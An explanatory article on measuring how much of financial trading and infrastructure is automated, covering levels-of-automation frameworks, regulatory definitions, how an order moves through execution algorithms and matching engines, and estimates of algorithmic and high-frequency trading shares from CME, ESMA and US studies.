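# How much of financial markets and critical infrastructure is run by algorithms

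## What counts as control by an algorithm, and how a share is calculated

An automated system decides or acts without a person approving each step. Such systems buy and sell securities, adjust the output of power stations every few seconds, switch traffic lights and guide some weapons to their targets. Much of this automation is decades old and has little to do with what people now call artificial intelligence (AI). Some newer systems learn from data or run on the language models behind chatbots. In most of these settings people still set the goals and limits, and they can often step in, though how quickly and how well they can do so varies widely.

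Journalists, regulators and firms often report the percentage of trading "done by algorithms" or of companies "using AI". These percentages are hard to compare because their compilers count different things and define "automated" differently. A figure for any one sector means little unless the reader knows which steps the machine performs and what the compiler counted.

### The control loop

A thermostat is the simplest automated system that most people own. The owner sets a target, say 20 °C. A sensor measures the temperature of the room, and the controller switches the boiler on if the reading is below the target. Then the sensor measures again. Engineers call this cycle a closed control loop, or feedback control, because each action affects the next measurement. A boiler on a plain timer runs for a set time whatever the temperature, which engineers call open-loop control.

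Crude thermostats only switch the heat on or off, so the room tends to overshoot the target a little. Better ones vary the heat with the size of the gap between the room's temperature and the target. Nobody approves the individual adjustments with either type, but the owner chose the 20-degree target and an engineer chose the rule for responding to a gap. People therefore still control the temperature from month to month, although the machine controls it from minute to minute. Much larger systems divide control in the same way.

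### Four functions that a machine can take over

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the loop more finely, into four functions that designers can automate: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Each function can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and the level can differ between functions in the same system. The thermostat performs all four alone, but other systems that people might describe as "run by a computer" automate them quite differently.

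| Arrangement | Gathering information | Analysing it | Choosing an action | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | machine | machine | machine | machine |
| Alarm screen that warns a technician of a failing pump | machine | machine | person | person |
| Crane that an operator steers by camera from a distant room | machine | person | person | machine |
| Program that works through a fund manager's decision to sell | both | person | person | machine |

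The fund manager's program, which traders call an execution algorithm, splits one large sale into perhaps a thousand small orders. For each one, it watches the market, works out how prices are moving, picks the moment and sends the order, so the program performs all four functions. But a person chose to make the overall sale, and the program carried out that choice. Both descriptions are correct, so an analyst who counts orders will get a different answer from one who counts decisions to sell.

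A person and a machine can also share a single step. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) treats the human and the automated module as two chains that go through the same four stages, where the results of one chain may give the other extra information. The final action can then come from the person, the module or both. Programs that sort customers into segments or recommend products do only the analysis and leave the choice to someone else. The automation status of a step can therefore be a fraction instead of a yes or no, as long as what the fraction measures is defined.

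Parasuraman and colleagues pointed out that automating one function also changes the work left to people and can give them new coordination to handle. A technician who used to walk round listening to pumps, for example, now has to judge whether an alarm is genuine. A table with "person" in two cells and "machine" in two others doesn't show how hard the person's work has become.

An older approach rates a whole system on a single scale. Sheridan and Verplank defined ten levels of automation for remote-controlled undersea work, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces their influence on the car industry's levels of driving automation and on similar scales for AI. Ben Shneiderman, in a 2020 text on the STS Roundtable site, objects that a single scale fits only cases where more automation means less human control. He also cites Sheridan's surprise, in 2000, at how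 seriously people had taken the levels. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the engineer David Kaber's defence of such frameworks, doubt that the frameworks help anyone design or operate a highly automated system, and call the underlying model one "of questionable predictive value". Their criticism concerns design and prediction, so the four functions still work well enough as a checklist of who does what.

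### Fixed rules, optimisation, machine learning and agents

The checklist doesn't specify how a machine arrives at its output. In a system of fixed rules, people write every rule in advance, such as turning the heat on below 20 degrees. In optimisation, a program starts with a goal and a set of limits and computes the best answer within them. A telephone company can use optimisation to divide bandwidth among its customers. Its engineers define what "best" means, and the program calculates the division throughout the day.

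In machine learning, developers fit a system's behaviour to data. A spam filter is the usual example. People label a large number of e-mails as spam or not spam, a training procedure finds patterns that separate the two piles, and the finished program sorts new messages by a rule that no person wrote. (A filter that blocks every message containing a word from a list would be a fixed rule, even though it does the same job.)

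An AI agent is a system, usually built on a large language model, that plans and carries out a series of actions through software tools. When someone asks it to move a meeting, it reads the calendars, writes to the participants, books another room, and tries a different date if one of them declines. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reports that the term has no widely accepted definition and that even the leading companies stress different properties. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic requires a language model to direct its own process and tool use. "Agent" may refer to a program that merely calls a tool, one that pursues an objective through many steps, or one that adapts over time, and these need quite different tests.

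Systems in use combine these techniques. A parcel company might forecast tomorrow's volume with machine learning, feed the forecast to an optimiser that plans the routes, and limit each driver's hours with a fixed rule. Calling the whole system "AI" would overstate how much of it uses machine learning.

The EU's AI Act draws the boundary differently, applying to "AI systems", which the Act distinguishes by their ability to infer from their input how to generate outputs. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude software that runs on rules "defined solely by natural persons", which presumably includes the thermostat. They also exclude systems that improve mathematical optimisation or speed up well-established methods, and mention linear and logistic regression in that context. *EU Commission Clarifies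 Definition of AI Systems* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, gives a bandwidth-allocation program as an example of an excluded system.

The line between optimisation and AI is not firm. Three paragraphs before the exclusion, the European Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that do make something an AI system, alongside expert systems whose knowledge human specialists wrote down. *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, points out a related oddity: the Commission puts optimisation systems out of scope while accepting that an AI system's own objective may be to optimise a cost function. The manager of a plant that runs on an optimiser could in good faith answer either yes or no when asked whether AI runs it.

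The legal definition of an AI system also doesn't depend on whether the program or a person acts. The European Commission interprets it to mean that a program can have enough autonomy if it produces a recommendation by itself from inputs that a person typed in, even if it doesn't keep learning once it is in use. So a program that only gives advice can be an AI system, while a thermostat, which acts entirely alone, is probably not one. A count of AI systems and a count of automated systems would overlap, but each would include systems that the other leaves out.

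### Human in the loop and human on the loop

Whatever the technique, a designer has to decide what role a person will have. With a human in the loop, the system takes an action only after a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The same fraud-detection program at a bank could flag a suspicious payment and wait for a clerk's decision, or block it at once while a clerk watches the list of blocked payments and stops the program if it starts making mistakes.

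Weapons policy uses much of the same vocabulary. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains the categories in Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons. The categories depend mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, and little on how sophisticated the weapon is. A weapon is semi-autonomous, or "human in the loop", if it engages only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected. It is "human on the loop" if operators can monitor and halt an engagement. It is "human out of the loop" if it can select and engage targets on its own after activation.

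Under the directive, certain "fire and forget" guided missiles count as human in the loop because a person picked the target, although the missile then takes many autonomous steps to reach it without further approval. Whether a human is in the loop therefore depends on which action is being classified, much as with the fund manager and the thousand small orders. According to a July 2026 article in Just Security, people also routinely conflate semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons, and the term "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning.

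*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) classifies agents by the role left to the user, who may be an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An approver hears from the agent only when it fails, reaches a risky state or needs consent for something consequential, and so is in the loop for a few actions and outside it for the rest. An observer can read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch, which is close to being on the loop. One open question the paper lists for the approver's role is how to prevent disengagement and meaningless approvals. If a person approves every line of a log without reading it, an analyst who counts approvals will credit that person with decisions that the machine in effect made.

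### The automated share

An automated share is a weighted average. Take all the units of some activity, give each unit *i* a weight *w* for how much it counts and a status *a* between 0 and 1 for how far a machine decided it or carried it out, and compute

$$S=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,a_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The arithmetic is trivial. The difficulty lies in choosing the units, the weights and the rule for *a*.

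Suppose a market has 100 trades of equal size: 50 between two machines, 40 between a machine and a human, and 10 between two humans. Everyone will give the machine-only trades a status of 1 and the human-only trades a status of 0, so the algorithmic share depends on the status given to the 40 mixed trades.

| Question | Status of a mixed trade | Calculation | Automated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| In how many trades are both sides machines? | 0 | 50 / 100 | 50% |
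| How many of the sides are machines? | ½ | (50 + 20) / 100 | 70% |
| In how many trades is at least one side a machine? | 1 | (50 + 40) / 100 | 90% |

The middle line is the same as counting 140 machine sides out of 200. Any of these numbers could truthfully be reported as the share of trading that is automated. The gap between the lowest and highest numbers always equals the share of mixed trades, so the choice of rule matters most where people and machines often trade with each other.

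A reader who has only one of the numbers cannot calculate the others. If 70% of sides are machines, the proportion of machine-only trades could be as low as 40%, in which case the other 60% are all between a human and a machine. It could also be as high as 70%, in which case the other 30% are all between humans.

Publishing the split solves this problem. *Automated Trading in Futures Markets* (Haynes and Roberts, 2019) does this for the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US regulator of futures (contracts to buy or sell something at a later date for a price agreed now). For each product, it gives the percentage of traded volume with an automated trader on both sides, on one side and on neither. It also counts separately the trades that people made off the electronic platform, in trading pits or through private block deals. The automated share depends on whether the denominator includes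 these trades. Every electricity futures trade in the data was non-electronic, so the automated share for that product is zero when divided by all volume and undefined when divided by electronic volume.

The automated share can depend as much on whether it is measured by orders, volume or value as on how mixed trades are treated. According to the National Law Review, staff of the same regulator studied 30 futures contracts from 2013 to 2018 and found that automated orders were smaller than manual ones. In an invented example, if eight automated orders are for 5 contracts each and two manual orders are for 30 each, machines account for 80% of the orders but 40% of the volume. Weighting by value would give a third figure if the contracts differed in price.

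Outside trading, the automated share can depend even more on the unit used to measure it. Imagine a power station whose operator sets its output once an hour, while a controller corrects the output every four seconds. The controller makes 900 decisions an hour and the operator makes one, so the automated share of decisions is 99.9%. Now suppose that, of the 100 megawatt-hours the station delivers, 98 follow from the operator's schedule and 2 from the corrections. The automated share of energy is then 2%. Both figures are fair, the first as a measure of how often the controller acts and the second as a measure of how much electricity its decisions account for.

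Automation in vehicles and aircraft is often measured by time, which can understate the importance of human control. A system that runs unaided for 23 hours out of 24 is 96% automated by time, but if people take over when conditions are bad, the remaining 4% may include most of the life-or-death decisions. An analyst could give that hour more weight but would have to justify the weight chosen.

The rule for *a* needs the same care outside trading. An analyst may count a unit as automated if a machine carried it out, or only if a machine also chose it. The fund manager's thousand small orders are 100% automated under the first rule, because a machine sent them, and 0% under the second, because a person decided to sell. If the question is about AI in particular, the analyst also has to split the automated units by technique, and most published figures are not broken down this way.

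### Dependence

A share describes who does the work while everything runs normally. It gives no hint of what would happen if the machine stopped. For that one can compare how much the activity gets through with the automation and without it:

$$D = 1-\frac{\text{manual throughput}}{\text{automated throughput}}$$

If an office handles 1,000 cases an hour with its automated system and its staff could manage 200 by hand, dependence is 1 − 200/1,000 = 0.8. Four fifths of the capacity would vanish with the system. At a dependence of 0 people could carry on at full speed, and at 1 nothing would move. (Should the staff turn out to be faster than the machine, the formula goes negative, and the sensible reading is zero.)

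The automated share of a task can be completely different from dependence on automation. Two offices may both process every case by machine, for an automated share of 100%, but dependence is 0 at the one that has kept enough trained staff to take over the full load and 1 at the one that has let everyone go. Dependence can also be high when the share is low. A device that disconnects a faulty power line within a fraction of a second acts rarely and accounts for almost none of the day's actions, but no human could do its job in time, so dependence for that task is total.

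The ratio leaves out demand at the time of the failure. Suppose 900 cases an hour are arriving at the office when the system fails, and the staff clear 200 an hour. The backlog grows by 700 an hour and reaches 4,200 after six hours. Once the system is restored, it can clear only 100 more cases an hour than arrive, so the backlog takes another 42 hours to clear. If the system had failed at night, with 150 cases arriving each hour, the staff would have kept up and people outside the office might not have noticed.

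Manual throughput is also much harder to observe than automated throughput. It depends on how many people can get to their desks, whether the paper forms still exist, and when anyone last practised. An outage or a realistic drill gives a better estimate than a staffing plan, but many organisations will have had neither recently.

### Why surveys of AI use measure something else

Figures on automation very often come from surveys that ask firms whether they use AI. In the formula above, the units are then firms, each firm has a weight of 1, and its status is 1 if anyone there uses AI for anything. The result is the share of firms that use AI, which doesn't measure how much activity machines decide or carry out.

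Suppose a sector has ten firms, one of which handles 91% of the business while the other nine handle 1% each. If the nine small firms use AI and the large one does not, a survey will show 90% adoption, but AI can account for at most 9% of the sector's activity. If only the large firm uses AI, and uses it for everything, adoption is 10% and the activity share is 91%. Weighting the answers by firm size would help a little, but the large firm might still answer yes when its only use of AI is a chatbot that drafts press announcements.

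The word "AI" in the question also makes the answers harder to interpret. A firm whose plant has run for thirty years on fixed rules and feedback control, with no one approving the individual steps, should answer no, and the survey will count it with firms that do everything by hand. A firm with an optimiser may answer either way. The answers also don't show how much a firm depends on its software, because nobody asked how many cases the staff could handle with the system switched off. A firm that tried out a chatbot last month gives the same answer as one that would close within an hour without its software.

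## How a stock or futures order passes through automated systems

Suppose a pension fund's investment committee decides to buy 500,000 shares of a company at about $20 each, or about $10 million in total. If the fund bought them all at once, it would use up the shares on offer near $20 and pay more and more for the rest. The fund's trader therefore spreads the purchase over the day, leaving most of the work to a chain of programs.

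### From the fund's decision to the execution algorithm

The trader receives the name of the share, the number to buy and perhaps a deadline or a maximum price. The trader can phone a broker and have a person there handle the order, as many funds still do. Crisil Coalition Greenwich's *U.S. Equity Program Trading Market Trends*, based on interviews with 249 North American traders in 2024, reports that US managers executed 46% of their program trades (orders for a whole basket of shares) electronically, up from 35% two years earlier.

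In this example the trader picks an execution algorithm from the broker's menu. According to *Algorithmic Trading* (2026), an overview by the consultancy iason, such an algorithm starts with a "parent" order and constraints on the time horizon, price, share of the market's volume and permitted venues. It splits the parent order into small "child" orders and continually determines how much to trade, when, where and how aggressively. An aggressive child order trades at once at the best price on offer, while a passive one waits at a better price and may not trade at all.

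While the algorithm runs, the trader can tighten the limits, speed it up, switch to another algorithm or cancel the rest of the order. Nobody approves the child orders individually, so the trader is only on the loop for them.

### A schedule based on expected volume

One common type of execution algorithm aims for the day's volume-weighted average price (VWAP), which is the total money paid for the share that day divided by the number of shares traded. It buys in proportion to the volume that the market usually trades at each time of day. If *Q* is the size of the parent order and *v* is the expected market volume in each period, the number of shares to buy in period *k* is

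$$q_k = Q\,\frac{v_k}{\sum_j v_j}$$

Here is a schedule for an invented day on which the market should trade 10 million shares, with a busy opening and close.

| Period | Expected market volume | Share of the day | Fund buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:30–10:30 | 2,400,000 | 24% | 120,000 |
| 10:30–11:30 | 1,400,000 | 14% | 70,000 |
| 11:30–12:30 | 1,100,000 | 11% | 55,000 |
| 12:30–13:30 | 1,000,000 | 10% | 50,000 |
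| 13:30–14:30 | 1,100,000 | 11% | 55,000 |
| 14:30–15:30 | 1,500,000 | 15% | 75,000 |
| 15:30–16:00 | 1,500,000 | 15% | 75,000 |

The fund buys 5% of the expected volume in every period. An even schedule (TWAP, for time-weighted average price) would instead buy about 77,000 shares an hour. That would be 3.2% of the market's volume in the first hour and 7.7% in the quiet hour after 12:30, when a large buyer is more likely to push the price up.

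If each child order is for 500 shares, the algorithm sends 1,000 orders over the day, including 240 in the first hour, or one every 15 seconds. Real algorithms vary the sizes and timing, partly so that other traders can't spot the pattern.

The volume forecast can be wrong. Suppose only 1 million shares trade in the first hour, and the trader has capped the fund's purchases at 10% of volume. The algorithm can buy at most 100,000 of the planned 120,000 shares and must buy the other 20,000 later. If the price rises above the trader's limit and stays there, the order ends the day unfinished, and a person has to decide whether to pay more or wait.

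A faulty algorithm could also buy too much. A program stuck in a loop might buy 2 million shares by sending 4,000 orders of 500, each within a 1,000-share limit. In its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, ESMA (2026), the EU's financial markets regulator, therefore expects firms to check the parent order, each child order and the running total. Firms must also have "hard blocks", which stop an order and which a trader can't override alone, and ESMA recommends adding "soft blocks", which warn the trader but let the order go ahead. The trader and an independent risk-control team must both monitor the algorithm as it runs. If something goes wrong, the firm can cancel its orders or use a kill switch, a control that stops an automated system, or a whole class of them, at once.

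### Routers, market makers and the matching engine

A popular share trades in many places. Exchanges handled 48% of US share volume in June 2025 and the rest traded elsewhere, according to *Retail Trading Insights in Equities and Options* (2025), a report by the US exchange operator MEMX. The fund's next program, a router, uses the current prices on each venue to choose where to send a child order. Some routers, called smart order routers, may also split the order again or change its price or timing. People choose the permitted venues in advance and can remove one during the day, but they don't see each routing decision before it takes effect.

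Many of the shares on offer come from market makers, firms that buy and sell throughout the day with their own money and earn the difference between their buying and selling prices. A market maker's program sets its quotes using market prices and the firm's holdings. It might offer to buy 500 shares at $20.00 and sell 500 at $20.02. If the fund keeps buying from it, the program may raise both prices by a cent. Staff set the largest position the program may hold and can withdraw its quotes, but the quotes change too often for anyone to review each one.

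The exchange's matching engine keeps a list of unfilled orders and pairs buyers with sellers. It usually fills the order with the best price first and, at equal prices, the earliest one. Suppose market maker A is offering 300 shares at $20.02, B arrived a moment later with 400 at the same price, and a third seller is asking $20.03. The fund's child order, for 500 shares at up to $20.02, buys 300 from A and 200 from B. Some futures markets instead divide an incoming order among the orders waiting at the same price, in proportion to their size, which would give A about 214 and B about 286.

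The engine applies the same fixed rule to every order and makes no forecasts. The exchange's managers choose the rule and can halt trading. The fund's trader can cancel an order that is still waiting but generally can't undo a completed trade.

### A small investor's order

Suppose someone in the United States uses a broker's app to buy 20 shares of the same company. The investor chooses the stock, the number of shares, and whether to set a price limit or take the best available price. If the order can trade immediately, the broker's system usually sends it to a wholesale market maker, a firm that trades directly with retail brokers' customers. The wholesaler's program compares the order with prices on the exchanges, sets a price, and typically sells the shares from the firm's own account, without going through an exchange's matching engine.

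Wholesalers handled 34% of US volume in June 2025, according to MEMX. Retail orders with price limits that prevent them from trading immediately typically go to exchanges, and the investor has time to change or cancel them. An order at the best available price is normally complete before the investor could reconsider.

A person started this trade and a program executed it, so it is a mixed trade, with a human on one side and a machine on the other.

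The size of a trade is not a reliable sign of who made it. Trades of fewer than 100 shares, called odd lots, rose from 57% of US share trades in January 2023 to 66% in August 2025. MEMX warns against treating this as a measure of retail trading, because professionals' algorithms frequently trade in odd lots and higher share prices also lead to smaller trades. If the pension fund's algorithm used child orders of 80 shares, they could easily be mistaken for small investors' purchases.

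### Kinds of automated trader

The pension fund automated the execution of its order but not the decision to buy. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* makes the same distinction, separating order execution algorithms from investment decision algorithms, which determine what to buy or sell.

Systematic funds also use programs to decide what to buy and sell. Such a fund might rank 1,000 companies every evening by how much their shares rose over the past year, calculate new holdings from the ranking and pass the orders to execution algorithms. Some firms use machine learning to produce the ranking. People choose the method and the amount of money at stake, and they can suspend the program, but no committee discusses individual purchases.

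Market makers use programs to choose when to trade and at what price, usually without judging whether the company is a good investment. Arbitrage programs look for inconsistent prices. If a seller on one exchange offers the share at $20.02 while a buyer on another bids $20.04, a program can buy 500 shares on the first and sell them on the second for a profit of $10 before costs. Other arbitrage programs compare index futures with the shares in the index. When the futures become too expensive relative to the shares, these programs sell futures and buy the shares, so a large order in one market can move prices in the other within moments.

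High-frequency trading (HFT) is algorithmic trading that relies on very high speed, many orders and short holding periods. It is common among market makers and arbitrage firms. EU law defines it by fast connections, no human intervention in individual orders and a high rate of messages. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* sets that rate at an average of at least two messages a second for one financial instrument, or four a second for all instruments on a venue, and counts mainly messages from firms trading for themselves. Two messages a second is 46,800 in a trading day of six and a half hours. The pension fund's algorithm would stay far below that even if it revised each of its 1,000 orders several times.

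### What the EU and CME count as automated

MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities trading, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of orders "with limited or no human intervention". The parameters include whether to start an order, its timing, price and quantity, and how to manage it afterwards. The definition excludes systems that only route orders, confirm them or process completed trades.

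ESMA considers trading algorithmic if an algorithm sets an order's price or timing, even if a trader approves every order. The law firm Macfarlanes, in *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, calls this interpretation broad and tells firms that it could cover seemingly basic order processing. Under this interpretation, almost every professional is an algorithmic trader, and ESMA describes professional trading without algorithms as "an exception nowadays". ESMA's briefing isn't binding, but ESMA wrote it to make national regulators' practice more consistent.

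Software that only points out an investment opportunity falls outside the definition, provided that the execution isn't algorithmic either. The exception for routers is harder to apply. ESMA exempts a program that only chooses the venue, but includes one that automatically moves the unfilled part of an order between venues as prices change. Each of those moves is also a choice of venue, so firms may disagree about which routers are exempt.

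The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) and its sister exchanges require every electronic order to be labeled as manual or automated, using a field called Tag 1028. CME Group's *Manual/Automated Trading Indicator (FIX Tag 1028)* (2019) defines automated orders as those "generated and/or routed without human intervention". An order is manual if a person enters it directly and the software sends it whole to the matching engine. If a person enters an order but an execution algorithm submits it in pieces, the pieces are automated. A trader who enters one order by hand while software enters related ones must label the hand-entered order manual and the others automated.

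CME's exchanges trade futures and options, so the comparison below treats the pension fund's purchase as if it were a futures order. It also applies the wording of both definitions regardless of where the trade takes place.

| Step | MiFID II, as ESMA reads it | CME Group's tag |
|---|---|---|
| Committee decides to buy | not algorithmic | no order to label yet |
| Trader picks an algorithm | not algorithmic | no order to label yet |
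| Algorithm splits the order | algorithmic | child orders are automated |
| Simple router chooses a venue | not algorithmic by itself | doesn't make a manual order automated if it goes through whole |
| Smart router changes size or timing | algorithmic | automated |
| Market maker's program quotes | algorithmic | automated |
| Matching engine pairs the orders | outside the definition | keeps the labels the orders arrived with |

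If software instead of the trader chose the execution algorithm, ESMA would count that step too. The matching engine falls under separate EU rules for trading venues' own systems. The text on EUR-Lex includes matching algorithms among those systems.

The two definitions may classify an order differently when a program prepares it and a trader approves it with a click. ESMA counts such an order as algorithmic. CME Group's *Point of Order Origination*, a guide for its clients, calls an order automated if it arises "without direct human interaction", and a firm could plausibly argue that the click makes the order manual.

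Exchanges that define automated entry the same way may also apply the definition to different messages. ICE's *IFUS Tag 1028 FAQ*, from a rival futures exchange, uses the same wording but exempts mass quotes, which market makers use to update many prices at once. A count of ICE's labels would therefore miss some of the most heavily automated activity on the exchange.

The pension fund's and the systematic fund's child orders all count as algorithmic under MiFID II and automated under CME's tag, although a committee made the pension fund's investment decision and a program made the systematic fund's. If the pension fund's trader had typed in the whole purchase as a single order and sent it straight to the exchange, CME's records would show one manual order instead of 1,000 automated ones.

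## Estimates of the automated share of trading

CME requires a label on every electronic order, which allows an unusually direct measurement of automated trading. Researchers who study share trading rarely have such labels, so they classify firms by their business, look for orders that only a fast machine is likely to send, or estimate from public data. Most of their work measures HFT, which is only part of automated trading. Consultancies and trade groups also publish figures, often without explaining their methods.

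### Labels on futures orders

Haynes and Roberts used CME's transaction records to calculate how much of the volume in each group of futures came from automated orders.

| Product group | Nov 2014 – Oct 2016 | Nov 2016 – Oct 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 48.5% | 55.5% |
| Energy | 57.5% | 66.5% |
| Metals | 54.1% | 67.6% |
| Interest rates | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| Share indices | 71.6% | 73.7% |
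| Currencies | 82.7% | 84.4% |

Weighting the groups by volume gives an automated share of about 70% for the whole market in the later period, up from 65%. People entered another 26% by hand, and nearly 4% did not go through the electronic platform. The automated share also varied widely within groups. In agriculture, it was 55% for grains and oilseeds but only 23% for dairy products.

These percentages count each side of a trade separately. In the E-mini S&P 500, a future on an index of 500 large US companies, 55.3% of volume had an automated order on both sides, 35.1% on one side and 8.9% on neither. Adding half of the 35.1% to the 55.3% gives the 72.9% that Haynes and Roberts report as the automated share. A journalist could just as accurately write that 90% of trading involved machines, or that 55% was entirely between machines. The corresponding figures in the invented market of 100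 trades were 70%, 90% and 50%.

The automated share also depends on the type of order. An outright order is for a contract with a single expiry date. A spread order usually buys one expiry and sells another, which lets an investor move a position out of a contract that is about to expire. In the E-mini S&P 500, automated orders made up 77% of outright volume but 32% of spread volume. Spread trades were only about 8% of electronic volume in that product, so they hardly affect its overall automated share. In crude oil, spread trades were nearly half of the volume, and the published breakdown implies that about 66% of total volume was automated. The automated share of some products therefore dips regularly as contracts approach expiry.

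A few hundred accounts do most of the automated trading. Haynes and Roberts call an account large on any day when it makes up at least 0.5% of a product's volume. In the E-mini S&P 500, 424 accounts were large on at least one day in the two years. Their trading on the days they were large made up 56.5% of all volume, and 93% of it was automated. More than 115,000 small accounts produced nearly all the rest, and less than half of their volume was automated.

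Trading firms apply the labels themselves, so the figures depend on firms labelling accurately. The labels also don't distinguish a pension fund's execution algorithm from a market maker's quoting program. But large automated traders often close half of their positions within a minute, which is far too fast for a pension fund, so much of the automated volume probably comes from market makers and other short-term traders.

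The automated share didn't rise in every market. In E-mini NASDAQ 100 futures, which track an index dominated by technology companies, it fell from 77% to 74% while volume grew by almost a third. The March 2019 update appears to be the last in the CFTC's series, so the newest of these figures are now eight years old.

### Two ways to identify HFT in Europe

ESMA's *High-frequency trading activity in the EU* (2014) uses data from national regulators on 100 stocks from nine countries in May 2013. According to Flanagan's *Esma Struggles to Define HFT* (2014), the data included about 10.5 million trades and 456 million messages, or about 43 messages per trade.

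ESMA measured HFT in two ways. The first counted all trading by firms whose main business is HFT. That method misses investment banks, which may have very fast trading desks but do many other things. ESMA therefore also looked at how long orders lasted before the trader changed or cancelled them. According to WatersTechnology's *HFT May Account for Three Quarters of European Equity Orders*, the second method works stock by stock, so a bank can count as a high-frequency trader in one company's shares and not in another's.

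| What ESMA counted | Share of value | Share of trades | Share of orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trading by HFT firms | 24% | 30% | 58% |
| Short order lifetimes, any firm | 43% | 49% | 76% |
| of which HFT firms | 19% | 25% | 55% |
| of which investment banks | 22% | 23% | 19% |
| of which others | 2% | 2% | 1% |

In its announcement, which appears in Mondo Visione's *ESMA Report Looks Into Extent Of HFT Activity In EU Equity Markets* (2014), ESMA calls 24% of value a lower bound and 43% an upper bound. The breakdown suggests that neither is really a bound. Trading by HFT firms came to 24% of value, but only 19 points of that passed the lifetime test. Someone who requires both an HFT firm and short-lived orders would get 19%. Someone who accepts either would add the banks' 22 points and the others' 2 points to the HFT firms' 24, and get 48%. (This assumes that ESMA used the same list of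 HFT firms for both methods.)

The choice of unit affects the estimate more than the choice of method. HFT firms sent 58% of the orders but accounted for only 24% of the value traded. For each euro traded, they sent more than four times as many orders as everyone else. A market maker that changes its quotes with every small price movement sends many orders that never trade, so the share of orders mainly reflects how often algorithms send orders, while the share of value reflects how much they trade.

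ESMA acknowledges that no available method measures HFT exactly. An earlier ESMA report, which Finextra covered, also looked at 100 stocks in nine countries and gave slightly different figures, 22% of value traded and 60% of orders. HFT was more common in the shares of larger companies and varied widely between exchanges, so an average for other stocks or venues could easily fall outside the range.

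### Estimating HFT from public US data

US exchanges publish prices and volumes but not who traded. In *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading*, Ibikunle, Moews and colleagues (2026) try to estimate high-frequency trading (HFT) using machine learning. They train a model to recognise HFT in public data, using a private Nasdaq dataset that identifies HFT firms but covers only 120 stocks in 2008 and 2009. They then apply the model to later years and thousands of other stocks.

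Nasdaq's data sort each trade into four types, with labels that separate two roles. In every trade, an arriving order trades with one already waiting in the list. The waiting order supplies liquidity, meaning the chance to trade at once, and the arriving order takes it.

| Type | Who took liquidity | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| HH | HFT firm | HFT firm |
| HN | HFT firm | someone else |
| NH | someone else | HFT firm |
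| NN | someone else | someone else |

For each stock on each day of 2009, Ibikunle and colleagues calculate the share of volume in which HFT firms took liquidity (HH plus HN) and the share in which they supplied it (HH plus NH). They train the model to predict both shares.

They then match every stock-day with 24 figures that anyone with access to the standard US trade and quote records can compute. These include the number of trades, the dollar volume, the number of shares waiting at the best prices, the gap between the best buying and selling prices, and how much the price moved.

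The model consists of many decision trees, each of which sorts stock-days into groups through a series of yes-or-no questions. In a hypothetical tree, the first question might be whether the stock traded more than 20,000 times that day and, if so, the next might be whether many shares were on offer at the best price. The prediction for each final group is the average HFT share of the training stock-days in it. A single tree would be unreliable, so the model averages the predictions of all the trees, which are built with some randomness in their questions.

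Ibikunle and colleagues chose the model's settings by repeatedly drawing 10,000 stock-days, training on three quarters of them and checking the predictions on the rest. In a harder test, they trained it on data from January to June 2009 and predicted July to December. They then applied the model to 8,314 US stocks from January 2010 to October 2023, about 9.4 million stock-days.

#### What the 2009 labels imply

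In the labelled data, HFT firms took liquidity in 33.1% of volume and supplied it in 25.0%. Since every trade has two sides, their share of all sides is the average of the two:

$$\frac{D+S}{2}=\frac{33.1\%+25.0\%}{2}\approx 29\%$$

Here *D* is the share in which HFT firms took liquidity and *S* the share in which they supplied it. The share of volume with an HFT firm on at least one side is harder to calculate, because adding *D* and *S* counts the trades between two HFT firms twice:

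$$P = D+S-HH$$

The published averages don't include HH, the share of volume with HFT firms on both sides, but it must be between zero and *S*, the share in which HFT firms supplied liquidity. If HFT firms never traded with each other, they were present in 58.1% of volume. If another HFT firm took the liquidity every time one supplied it, they were present in 33.1%. If they traded with each other about as often as chance would suggest, the share was roughly 50%.

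All these percentages are averages over stock-days, apparently not weighted by volume, so a quiet day in a small company's shares counts as much as a busy day in a large company's. Suppose HFT firms are on 50% of the sides in a stock that trades 9 million shares a day and 10% in one that trades 1 million. The simple average is 30%, but their share of the combined volume is 46%. Ibikunle and colleagues find more HFT in heavily traded stocks, so HFT firms were probably on more than 29% of the sides across total US volume in 2009.

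By the model's estimates, high-frequency traders (HFTs) took liquidity in an average of 31.6% of trading volume from 2010 to 2023 and supplied it in 20.8%. They therefore made up 26% of trading when both sides of each trade are counted, and were on at least one side of between 31.6% and 52.4% of volume. The yearly average for taking liquidity rose from roughly 27% in 2010 to 31% in 2019, while the average for supplying it stayed near 19% and then rose in 2020 and 2021. If the model is right, HFT grew only modestly in the decade after it became widely known.

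#### How well the model is likely to work

Ibikunle and colleagues tested their estimates against events that should have changed the amount of HFT. In October 2011 Nasdaq cut the delay in one of its data feeds from three milliseconds to one, which makes speed more valuable, and the predicted HFT shares for taking and supplying liquidity rose by 0.7% and 1.1% of their previous levels. In July 2017 another US exchange, NYSE Amex, introduced a deliberate delay of 700 microseconds, and the predicted shares fell by 2.8% and 4.6%. All four changes were in the expected direction, but they are little evidence that the levels are accurate, since a model whose estimates were always ten points too high could pass the same tests.

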